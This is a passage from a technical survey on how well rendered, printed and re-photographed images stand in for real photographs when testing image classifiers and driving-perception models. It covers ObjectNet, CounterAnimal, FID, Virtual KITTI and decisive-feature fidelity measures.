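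Print size also mattered much more to some models than to others. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 20% on the small prints to 70% on the large ones, while the largest DINOv2's rose only from 89% to 95%. A tester therefore can't assume that printing will lower two models' accuracy by the same amount.

The released benchmark and the unzoomed small prints differ by 25 points under automatic exposure but by less than four under the best fixed manual setting. Exposure therefore seems to explain most of the difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's camera may have set its exposure for a large white page, leaving the small picture too dark. But their own small prints were also on white pages, and automatic exposure worked well there, so the page can't be the whole explanation. The two setups also differed in their cameras, lights and print quality.

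The set-up also changed which method looked better. Baek and colleagues had designed the second dataset to test Lens, a program that picks the camera setting at which the classifier is most confident. On the benchmark's versions of the 20 pictures, Lens beat automatic exposure by about 21 points. Automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all four new set-ups, and it also did better in a small trial with four solid objects. Twenty pictures are too few to establish which method is better in general, but the results show that a large advantage in one set-up may not appear in another.

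Re-photography affects current models too. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests 58 models on converting page images into text, tables and formulas. The test has 1,475 rendered pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version. The real versions are phone photographs of prints, photocopies or screens, along with some compressed screenshots. The average score was 3.3 points lower on the digitally degraded versions than on the clean ones, and 11.6 points lower on the real ones, so the simulated defects were a poor substitute for reproducing the pages.

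The ranking changed as well. TeleOCR, a specialised page reader, led on the clean pages with 87.2 out of 100 but scored 69.1 on the real versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from sixth place to first, although its score fell from 80.0 to 75.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about two points higher on the real versions than on the clean ones. Someone who tested only the real versions might have blamed TeleOCR's errors on difficult page layouts, even though it read the same pages much better as clean renders.

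### Reproducing both versions

To isolate the factor, the tester needs to print or re-photograph both the version that fails and the ordinary version, then compare them. Suppose a classifier recognises a mug in 90% of renders with its normal glaze and 40% with a zebra skin. The tester prints only the zebra mug, and the classifier recognises it in 30% of the photographs, 60 points below the ordinary render. If the classifier recognises a print of the normally glazed mug in 75% of photographs, then printing and photographing account for 15 of those points, and the zebra skin accounts for the other 45.

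As with the rendering gap, this subtraction removes only what affects both versions equally. A printer may blur narrow stripes but reproduce a plain glaze well, which would change the effect of the zebra skin. Printing both mugs again on another printer, or at a larger size, would help to detect such a change. If the skin causes a 45-point drop with one printer and a 20-point drop with another, much of its effect depends on the printing. Printing several copies on each printer would show how much the colours vary by chance.

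A test of pose needs only one print, because the tester can photograph the same mug upright and on its side. The plastic and colours are the same in both pictures, although the print's ridges may reflect light differently once the mug is turned.

The classifier also has to recognise the ordinary print often enough to avoid a floor effect. If it does so in only 20% of photographs, as ResNet-50 did with the small paper prints, the tester should improve the print or the photography before testing the factor.

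For re-photography, both renders should appear on the same screen or paper, at the same size and under the same light. Automatic exposure is risky because a camera may brighten a dark texture and darken a pale one, adding a second difference between the pictures. Camera settings should also be controlled because the outputs of image models contain information about how a picture was taken as well as what it shows. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), simple classifiers trained on these outputs could predict the camera settings used for ImageNet-ES pictures. The tester should photograph both renders at the same series of manual settings and compare them setting by setting.

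## What do controlled photographs say about viewpoint and background?

Researchers can also photograph ordinary objects instead of rendering them, while controlling the viewpoint or the background. If a classifier does worse on photographs of chairs from behind than of the same chairs from the front, a rendering flaw cannot be the cause. But researchers have less control with a camera than with a renderer, and changing the viewpoint usually changes something else too.

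### Ways to control a photograph

| Method | What the tester varies | What stays the same | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turntable | Horizontal angle | Object, background, distance | Light on the object |
| Arc of cameras | Vertical angle | Object and the light on it | Background |
| Drone | Angle around and above a large object | Object and, briefly, the sunlight | Background, often distance |
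| Walk-around video | Horizontal angle | Object and the light on it | Background, distance, blur |
| Instructions to photographers | Pose, angle, room | Nothing exactly | Object, phone, light, clutter |

When a mug rotates on a turntable under fixed lamps, its highlights move and different sides fall into shadow, so the photographs differ in lighting as well as viewpoint. Using an arc of cameras around a still mug avoids this problem, but the background then changes with camera height, from the tabletop in high shots to the wall in low ones.

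iLab-20M, a dataset that Ali Borji and two colleagues released in 2016, combines the two methods. They put toy vehicles on a turntable and photographed them with 11 cameras on an arch at 8 turntable positions, under different lights and against different backgrounds. A tester can therefore find pairs of pictures that differ in only one setting. As with small 3D prints, though, a toy lorry may not look like a real one.

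For larger objects, the camera has to move. CO3D contains about 1.5 million video frames of roughly 19,000 objects from 50 everyday categories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filmed each object while circling it. The object and the room stay the same throughout each video, but the background behind the object changes as the worker moves.

Instructing many photographers is the least controlled method. Each photographer uses a different object, phone and room, so the tester assigns the poses and angles at random so that these other differences should roughly balance out over many pictures.

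### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) gave such instructions to thousands of Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker chose an object they owned from a short list, and a phone app told them which room to take it to (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom). The app then showed an animated box turning into one of 50 rotations. The box stayed on the camera view while the worker matched the object to it and took the picture from above, from the side or from 45° in between. Workers could get within about 20° of the requested rotation. They saw no example pictures of most objects, because an example might have influenced which mug or chair they picked.

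5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 kinds of object. They removed many because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen (23%), because workers at a shared site had used the same backgrounds (20%), or because the object was in the wrong room or the picture contained private information (10%).

They then tested six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also includes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of the same kinds. ResNet-152, one of the six, recognised only 29% of the objects. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95% correctly, so most of the pictures contained enough information to identify the object.

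This is good evidence that classifiers of that period did much worse on household objects in unarranged settings, and that rendering didn't create the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause. For each kind of object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms from best to worst for ResNet-152, then averaged the rankings over all kinds. The best room scored about 15 points higher than the worst. The same method gave a difference of 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. Barbu and colleagues conclude that these three factors explain much of the drop.

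But ranking the rooms after seeing the results exaggerates the difference between them. Each shared kind of object has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If the classifier had a 29% chance of being right in every room, luck alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. It would also put the best of the three camera angles about 10 points above the worst. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the classifier scored close to 0% on some kinds of object, and scores that low vary less by luck. The rooms and angles may well matter, but to measure how much, a tester should pick the best room using half of the pictures and compare the rooms on the other half.

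Barbu and colleagues also tested whether the phone pictures themselves caused the failures. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. If an unfamiliar photographic style had caused the failures, a few examples should have helped more. However, retraining the last layer doesn't change which features the network extracts, so a style that disrupted those features would have remained a problem.

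### The dispute over cropping

ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, while ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up. If a classifier answers "table" for a picture of a banana on a table, it is marked wrong only because the label is "banana". For this reason, *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures in the categories it shares with ImageNet, and tested classifiers on only the contents of the boxes.

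In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) reports that cropping pictures to a box around the object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points when he used his own code for both versions. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The cropped scores were only 10 to 15 points above those Barbu and colleagues published, because Borji got lower scores than they did on the full pictures. He suggests that they may have averaged the classifier's answers over several altered copies of each picture, which he didn't do. He notes that even if cropping added 25 points to their best scores, ObjectNet would still be harder than ImageNet.

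Cropping removes other objects, but it also makes the labelled object larger in the picture, so the gain can't all be due to removing clutter. Painting over the surroundings without enlarging the object would separate the two effects. The result still fits Leclerc and colleagues' finding that the classifier missed the mug more often against cluttered backgrounds in rendered images.

Borji also found pictures with wrong labels, including a pillow and a skirt, and others he thought people would struggle to recognise, such as a tennis racket and a shovel. A model therefore can't be expected to reach 100% on this dataset.

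### Current scores

Newer models have largely closed the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper on image models trained on 5.4 billion captioned web pictures, reports scores for three model sizes.

| Model size (parameters in the image network) | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet, 113 shared kinds (%) | ObjectNet, all 313 kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
| 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
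| 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |

The largest model scores higher on the ObjectNet categories that overlap with ImageNet's than on ImageNet itself. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them easily confused. But a 40-point deficit on ObjectNet has clearly disappeared, and ObjectNet scores rose faster than ImageNet scores as the models grew.

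This suggests that much of the original drop was a coverage failure. Barbu and colleagues had expected the benefits of more data to level off and thought new designs might be needed. The newer models differ from the 2019 ones in both design and data, so these scores don't show which mattered more. Some of the improvement could also come from training on ObjectNet's test pictures, which have been online since 2019. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around every picture so that others could detect such leaks.

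### Unstable viewpoints

*Not all Views are Created Equal* compares viewpoints in two collections, one of which the researchers describe as rendered. They tested nine models that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which other programs can use to classify it. A view v is unstable if turning the camera slightly changes the features a lot:

instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over the nearby views u

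Here f(v) stands for the features of view v, and d measures how different two sets of features are. The researchers set the threshold so that about 3% of views counted as unstable, then used a clustering program to divide the unstable ones into two groups. One group contains "accidental" views, which hide the object's shape, like a painting seen edge-on. The other group contains unusual views that the model probably rarely saw in training.

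The first collection was the "Spins" part of Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO), with 72 pictures each of 8,200 household products, taken 5° apart, and the second was CO3D. The researchers call the ABO pictures renderings, but this may be a mistake, because a turntable also produces evenly spaced pictures of products. If they are photographs, the study compares tidy product pictures with CO3D's home videos and doesn't test rendering.

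The table shows two tests. In the first, CLIP chose a category name for each picture without further training. In the second, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of each of the nine models. The average drops are calculated from their published scores.

| Kind of view | CLIP on ABO (%) | CLIP on CO3D (%) | Average drop for nine models, ABO (points) | Average drop for nine models, CO3D (points) |
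|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.2 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Unusual | 22.5 | 68.5 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| Accidental | 0.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

All nine models did best on stable views and worst on accidental ones in both collections. With a trained classifier, the drop on accidental views was also close in size across the two collections, but the drop on unusual views was less similar. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, lost 14.1 points on unusual views in ABO and 0.8 in CO3D, while DeiT III lost slightly more in CO3D than in ABO. CLIP without further training lost more in ABO on both accidental and unusual views, whether the loss is measured in points or in log-odds.

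The models also agreed more about which views were accidental than about which were unusual. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of views that both put in a group by the number that at least one put there. This overlap averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones. Even 0.12 is well above chance, which would give less than 0.02 for groups this small. An accidental view hides information from every model, while whether a view is unusual depends more on what each model was trained on, so we would expect this pattern if many of the unusual views were coverage failures.

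Some of the errors also seem to come from hard views. LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures in words, called a dresser a book when the dresser was shown from an accidental angle, and called a mattress a computer. A dresser does look like a book from that angle, and nothing suggests that the surroundings misled the model.

However, the groups differ in more than viewpoint. Flat things such as paintings have edge-on views and round vases don't, so the accidental group probably contains different products from the stable group. CLIP's 0.8% may partly reflect products it can't name from any angle. The trained classifiers could instead get edge-on views right through a shortcut, by learning that a thin vertical line is usually a painting. In CO3D, the unstable frames also include blurred pictures and partly hidden objects. Comparing stable and unstable views of the same objects, after removing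 the blurred frames, would give a cleaner estimate of viewpoint's effect.

### Hard frames in renders and videos

If an odd viewpoint causes a failure, showing the model a more ordinary view should fix it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this on renders and real video in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. Their method, FoCaL, passes a single picture to TRELLIS, a program that builds a 3D object from it and renders that object from other angles. FoCaL then scores how typical each new picture looks and gives the most typical one to the classifier.

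They tested a version of CLIP adapted to objects cut out of their backgrounds, so the surroundings are unlikely to have caused the failures.

| | Objaverse renders | CO3D videos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 46,207 3D objects | 18,619 videos |
| Filter based on the classifier | At least 10% of an object's renders correct, and one clearly dominant answer | One frame with over 80% confidence in the right label and another with under 30% |
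| Filter based on picture quality | None | GPT-4o mini rejected frames with blur, cut-off objects or bad outlines |
| What remained | 14,789 objects | 1,504 frames |
| Accuracy before FoCaL | 12.0% (each object's worst view) | 5.7% |
| Accuracy after FoCaL | 62.0% | 49.5% |

The two results show similar gains, of 50 and 44 points, but the starting scores were low largely because Singhal and colleagues had picked views on which the classifier gave little probability to the right label. Almost any change will move such scores back towards the average, as it will for objects that testers choose because a model recognises them.

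Their own comparisons show how large this effect may be. Tilting the chosen CO3D frames by a random angle raised accuracy from 5.7% to 38.8%, three-quarters of FoCaL's gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tilting a picture taken from steeply above may resemble walking around the object, or that they selected fragile frames where any small change helps. On the Objaverse renders, when the original was the worst view, a random view of the rebuilt object scored 56.2%, not far below FoCaL's 62%. So for both renders and videos, the classifier does much worse on its worst view of an object than on most others, but choosing the most typical view adds only a little more.

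The filters also affect how common viewpoint failures seem. In about 60% of the CO3D videos, the classifier recognised at least one frame confidently but gave the right label less than 30% confidence in another. Singhal and colleagues took one such hard frame from each of these videos, and GPT-4o mini rejected 86.5% of the frames for poor quality. That left a clean hard frame from about 8% of all the videos. The true share is probably higher, because a video whose chosen frame was rejected might have contained other, cleaner hard frames.

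Neither collection can show whether the same angles are worst for renders and photographs, because Singhal and colleagues ranked each object's views by the classifier's confidence and didn't report which angles ranked lowest. Neither collection includes views from underneath. They rendered the Objaverse inputs only from the upper half of the sphere around each object, and they note that CO3D mostly contains footage shot from above in a horizontal circle around the object.

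### Animals against unusual backgrounds

The closest photographic test for backgrounds is CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset of unedited wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, an app where people record the plants and animals they see. *SwordBench* (2026) says the dataset covers 45 kinds of animal from ImageNet and divides the pictures by whether the background is common for the animal, as snow would be for a polar bear, or uncommon, as grass would be.

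*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that a CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's common set and 46.6% of its uncommon set. The higher error rate on the uncommon set is consistent with the rendered tests by Bordes and colleagues, where a model could recognise an elephant on a road but not in a museum. But the background may not explain all of the 14.5-point difference. Agarwal and colleagues note that CounterAnimal's makers used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the pictures, which would make the difference larger for CLIP. The animals also differ between the two sets. Flamingos, for example, tend to stand in different poses.

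To find out what caused the errors, Agarwal and colleagues hid parts of each picture and measured how much the model's support for its answer fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the parts that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. The rate of such errors was 6.23% in the common set and 7.26% in the uncommon one. Whether these are percentages of all pictures or only of the errors, they account for less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also concludes that reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain the differences that CLIP models show on CounterAnimal.

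This method probably misses some of the background's influence. A model may rely mainly on the bird to narrow the answer to two similar species, then choose between them based on the snow or grass. Agarwal and colleagues would count that error as a confusion between similar animals, although the background determined the answer. A better test would check whether the wrong species usually lives in the habitat shown.

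Even with such a check, the effects of the animal and its background can be hard to separate. The ptarmigan, a northern grouse, is white in winter and brown in summer, so photographs taken on grass and on snow usually show birds of different colours. A renderer can put the same white bird on both backgrounds.

Some later tests have gone back to artificial pictures to regain control. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of surroundings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. But the editing model may also have altered the objects, and the average includes any drop caused by the editing itself. Using the model to redraw each object in its usual surroundings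 would have provided a control. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from errors that GPT-4o made on questions about existing benchmark images and identifies those that a misleading cue probably caused. It then generates new scenes with and without the cue, so its comparisons still depend on generated images.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) keeps the original CounterAnimal photographs and plants the shortcut in the training data. The researchers train a classifier to tell two similar animals apart, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, using pictures in which one always appears on snow and the other always on grass. They then test it mainly on pictures with the backgrounds swapped, where a classifier that relies on the background should fail badly. This provides a control with a known answer and real photographs, but it tests whether a model will learn a shortcut from biased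 training data, not whether a finished model already uses one.

### Where photographs fall short

Some of the most dramatic failures on rendered images have no counterpart in these collections. ObjectNet leaves out animals and anything too large, dangerous or fixed in place, so it can't be used to test the overturned vehicles that Alcorn and colleagues rendered. Its backgrounds are all indoors, in four rooms, so it can't be used to confirm that a mug is easier to recognise against a field or a mountain. None of the collections includes a teapot with elephant skin. To photograph scenes like these, a tester has to build or print something.

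Photographers' habits also affect the pictures, even when the tester gives instructions. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to hold some objects than others, and that some objects are hard to balance in the requested pose. Such an object may appear less often in its most difficult rotations, or a hand may cover part of it. A tester could then mistake the effect of the hand for the effect of the pose.

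Another disadvantage of web photographs is that a model trained on billions of web pictures may have had them in its training data. If that data included more of the common pictures than the uncommon ones, the background will seem to matter more than it does. New renders and new photographs that aren't online yet avoid this problem.

Finally, a large number of photographs may show only a few objects. iLab-20M has more than 20 million pictures of about 700 toys in 15 categories, which is fewer than 50 toys per category, so its pictures are far from independent. ObjectNet has only about 160 pictures per category, but they come from many homes and probably show many different objects, which makes them a better sample of the images a classifier will be used on.

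## How is the gap between renders and photographs measured?

Ordinary photographs rarely match a tester's renders, so researchers have developed several ways to measure the gap more directly. These range from comparing whole collections of pictures to comparing what a model relies on in a single photograph and in its matching render. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes measures of this gap from measures of how well a system transfers from simulation to the real world.

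### Distances between collections

One widely used score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) defines. A pretrained network called Inception first calculates a list of features for every picture. The tester fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the photographs' features and another to the renders' features. FID is the squared distance between the two distributions:

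FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

The subscripts r and s stand for real and synthetic, μ is the average of the features, Σ is a table of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up a table's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 5 in photographs and 8 in renders, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, FID is 9 + 1 = 10.

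The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features but doesn't assume a bell shape. A function k, the kernel, gives any two pictures a similarity score, and the tester averages it over many pairs:

KID = average k(photo, photo) + average k(render, render) − 2 × average k(photo, render)

KID is close to zero when the two collections have the same distribution of features.

FID and KID do not need matched pictures, which is convenient but makes them sensitive to differences in content. If the photographs show mugs in kitchens and the renders show mugs on a white background, both scores will be large even with a perfect renderer. They also depend on Inception's features, which may differ from those the tested model uses.

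Small samples are another problem. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) rendered a near copy of one real image and cut the pictures into six patches to calculate FID. Its most realistic render scored 122.80. Inception usually produces 2,048 features, so Σ contains about two million separate values, far too many to estimate from six patches.

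A third method is to train a classifier to tell photographs from synthetic pictures. If the best possible classifier is right in a share A of cases, with equal numbers of each kind, the distance between the collections is

d = 2A − 1

The gap d is 0 if the best possible classifier can only guess whether a picture is a render or a photograph, and 1 if it never makes a mistake. A real classifier may miss some differences, so its accuracy on new pictures gives a lower estimate of d.

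### Pictures that a network can easily detect

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, applied this test to 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four image generators used the captions as prompts. Three generators recreated the whole set and the fourth made 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200. A classifier built on V-JEPA, a network whose training data didn't include ImageNet, distinguished the real pictures from the synthetic ones almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic ones look photorealistic to people.

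Odunlami and colleagues also point out that two collections can be very close in Wasserstein distance, the type of distance FID is based on, and still be completely separable. Suppose every brightness value in the photographs is even, and each synthetic picture is a copy with all values one unit higher. The copies look the same as the originals, but a program that checks for odd numbers can separate them without error.

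A detectable difference between renders and photographs may not matter to the model under test. For example, a classifier that recognises bears could ignore whether the brightness values are odd or even. Similarly, a network can easily detect re-photographed pictures, but re-photography at the best camera setting hardly affected the largest DINOv2 model.

A classifier that can detect the difference between synthetic pictures and photographs can perform very differently on the two. Odunlami and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic pictures and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones. They say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic pictures alone, those that made more errors on synthetic pictures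 also tended to make more on photographs.

These pictures came from generators, not renderers, so the study doesn't show how easily a network can detect renders. A caption also leaves out much of a photograph's content, such as the animal's exact pose, so the classifier may have used some differences in content.

### Pixel differences in matched pairs

A matched pair is a photograph and a render of the same object or scene in nearly the same arrangement. The simplest comparison takes the difference between the two pictures at each of the N pixel values, squares it and averages the results:

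MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵣ − xₛ)²

Engineers often convert this mean squared error (MSE) to a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ratio is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels. Two other common measures are SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's internal activations for the two pictures.

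Small misalignments can account for most of the error in a pixel-by-pixel score. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel is wrong, yet the picture looks the same. *RenderBench* (2026), which compares generated videos with real ones frame by frame, therefore allows a small shift when matching edges.

Pixel scores also don't depend on the model being tested. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, prove that if a model gives nearly the same output for every picture within a distance ε of a render, and the photograph lies within that distance, the model's outputs on the two will nearly match. The result guarantees nothing for a photograph further away, however realistic the render looks. The two-pixel shifts that caused errors in Inception-v3 suggest that ε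 can be tiny. But a wall of the wrong colour may change thousands of pixels without affecting the model's answer.

### Cloned driving videos

Many of the matched pairs in this research come from Virtual KITTI, which Gaidon, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016). They used the game engine Unity to rebuild five videos from KITTI, a collection recorded from a car in Karlsruhe. They used the recorded positions to place the cars and the camera, so each clone follows the real video frame by frame. They added buildings and trees by hand, and adjusted the sun until the brightness and shadows looked right.

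They then ran a car detector trained on real pictures, together with two programs that track cars from frame to frame, on both versions. Their main score was

tracking accuracy = 1 − (missed cars + false alarms + identity switches) / true cars

where the counts cover all frames, and an identity switch means that the tracker confused one car with another.

| Average over five videos (%) | First tracker, real | First tracker, clone | Second tracker, real | Second tracker, clone |
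|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 81.7 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Overlap of predicted and true boxes | 85.7 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Cars tracked at least 80% of the time | 73.9 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| Detections that were correct | 96.2 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 |
| Cars detected | 88.1 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.9 |

Gaidon and colleagues conclude that the gap is small, but the close match in accuracy is partly a result of how they tuned the trackers. They chose the settings separately for each pair of real and rendered videos, using a formula that rewarded high accuracy on both and penalised any difference between them. The match therefore shows that some settings work about equally well on both versions, but it doesn't show that ordinary settings would.

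The detector also missed more cars on the clones but raised fewer false alarms, and these two differences partly cancel in the accuracy score. Gaidon and colleagues attribute the larger differences in the second and third rows mainly to the labels. People drew the boxes on the real videos, often making them slightly too large and treating half-hidden cars inconsistently, while software calculated the boxes for the clones. A difference in scores can therefore come from the labels rather than the pictures.

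*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) rebuilt the same scenes with newer lighting and tested more tasks. The size and even the direction of the gap depended on the task and the scene.

| Task | Score | Real | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking cars, all five scenes | Accuracy (higher is better) | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Matching two cameras' views, scene 1 | Error in pixels | 1.64 | 0.99 |
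| Matching two cameras' views, scene 2 | Error in pixels | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Estimating depth from one camera, scene 1 | Relative error | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Estimating depth from one camera, scene 2 | Relative error | 0.108 | 0.226 |

A tester who had measured only tracking would have missed that the depth program's error doubled on the clone of scene 2.

A small gap on clones also doesn't validate tests in which the scene changes. In the four-cell comparison, it shows that g, the gap on ordinary scenes, is small, but it doesn't measure the interaction d. When Cabon and colleagues ran a tracker on the old and new clones, its average accuracy on each was within 0.3 points of its accuracy on the real videos. Yet simulated rain lowered accuracy by 29.8 points in the old version and 16.5 in the new one. They caution that the two versions produce weather in very different ways. At least one of those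 figures must be a poor estimate of the effect of real rain, and we can't tell which from the results on ordinary clones.

### Comparing answers object by object

Average scores can match even when a model fails on different objects in each version. To detect this, Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare a detector's performance on each object in the photograph with its performance on the same object in the render. If the simulator is faithful, the detector should do badly on the same objects in both. For N objects, the measure is

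IPD = (1/N) Σ |pᵣ − pₛ|

where p is the overlap between the detector's box and the true box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The invented scores below show how this differs from comparing averages.

| | Photograph | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rock 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rock 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average overlap | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
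| IPD | – | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Simulator B gives exactly the right average, but the detector fails on a different rock than it does in reality. Simulator A is much more useful for finding the rocks that will cause failures in reality.

Chen and Negrut used IPD to compare two models of how light reflects from a lunar landscape. With a detector trained on real photographs, IPD was 0.23 for a general-purpose model and 0.32 for the Hapke model, which planetary scientists use for surfaces such as the Moon's. They conclude that the general-purpose model produced more realistic pictures. But IPD also depends on the detector. When they used one trained on the general-purpose renders, IPD between those renders and the photographs was 0.38 instead of 0.23.

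As in the studio room, some of the difference may come from small shifts in the object or camera, which repeated photographs would reveal. The measure also leaves out false alarms, since it uses only the best box for each real rock. And a detector can place the same box in both pictures for different reasons, such as the rock's outline in one and its shadow in the other.

### Comparing internal features

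To look inside the model, a tester can compare the features that it calculates for the two pictures. In *ReVeal* (2026), a study of simulators for testing robots, researchers use cosine similarity:

similarity = (fᵣ · fₛ) / (|fᵣ| |fₛ|)

Here fᵣ and fₛ are the feature lists for the photograph and the render. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional. The features come from DINOv2 and SigLIP, networks that some robot-control programs use to process camera images.

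Most of a model's features may have nothing to do with its answer. Suppose a driving model has 100 features but uses only two to decide when to turn, one for lane markings and one for shadows. In the photograph, the lane feature is 1 and the shadow feature is 0, while in the render these values are reversed. If the other 98 features are all 1 in both pictures, the similarity is 98/99, or 0.99. If the model turns whenever either of the two features is active, it gives the same answer for both pictures. You can't tell from the similarity or the output that the model has switched from lane markings to shadows.

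### Comparing decisive evidence

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, therefore compare only the parts of each picture that drive the model's answer. They call their measure Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), and it works as follows:

1. The tester freezes the model, so that nothing about it changes during the test.
2. A search program looks for the smallest change to the photograph that would alter the model's output. It masks some pixels and fills the hole with plausible content.
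3. The program repeats the search from several random starting points and averages the masks. The result is a map of the areas that matter most to the output.
4. The program makes a second map for the render in the same way, without using the first.
5. The tester averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compares the two:

DFF = (1/256) Σ (Mᵣ − Mₛ)²

M is a map's value in one cell, and the sum runs over all 256 cells. If one map is 1 and the other 0 in 64 cells, and the maps agree in the rest, DFF is 0.25. A lower DFF is better, despite the word "fidelity". A low value indicates mechanism parity, meaning that the same image evidence drives the model's decision on the photograph and on its matched render.

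Safaei and colleagues applied this to 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They tested a steering-angle prediction model and two parts of the YOLOP network, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. They used 1,701 pairs to find the normal range of DFF and the other 425 for testing.

| Model | DFF below which 90% of pairs fell | DFF below which 95% fell | Correlation between output agreement and DFF | 95% interval |
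|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.064 | 0.087 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Drivable area | 0.570 | 0.699 | −0.09 | −0.28 to 0.11 |
| Lane lines | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.13 | −0.08 to 0.33 |

The correlations are all weak, whereas they would be strongly negative if matching outputs implied matching evidence. Safaei and colleagues conclude that DFF captures something that output comparisons miss. However, noisy maps would also produce weak correlations, even if outputs and evidence were closely linked.

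They also redrew the renders with an image generator and tuned it to reduce the differences in pixels, outputs and evidence together.

| Model | Change in image similarity | Change in output agreement | Change in DFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.208 | +0.178 | −0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.187 | +0.208 | −0.025 |
| Lane lines | +0.165 | +0.319 | −0.008 |

The pictures and outputs moved much closer to the real ones, while the evidence for lane lines hardly changed. In one pair they examined in detail, tuning the generator for the drivable-area output alone cut the output error by 74% but raised DFF from 0.541 to 0.630. They worry about this pattern, although a single pair can't show how common it is.

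A map alone doesn't identify the objects that influence the model, so *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to label the road, buildings, sky and so on, then averages the map values for each label. In the renders, sky and walls mattered more to the steering model than in the photographs, and traffic signs and buildings mattered less. Relying on the sky to steer would be a plausible shortcut, but the steering maps may be unreliable. In a check on 50 synthetic pictures, the steering search typically ended 0.40 away from its target output, five times the researchers' reference value of 0.08.

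### A planted shortcut

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether DFF detects a known shortcut. They retrained two copies of the steering model on pictures with a small patch added to the top left. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the steering angle and the road did not. For the other, the patch was meaningless, so the copy had to use the road.

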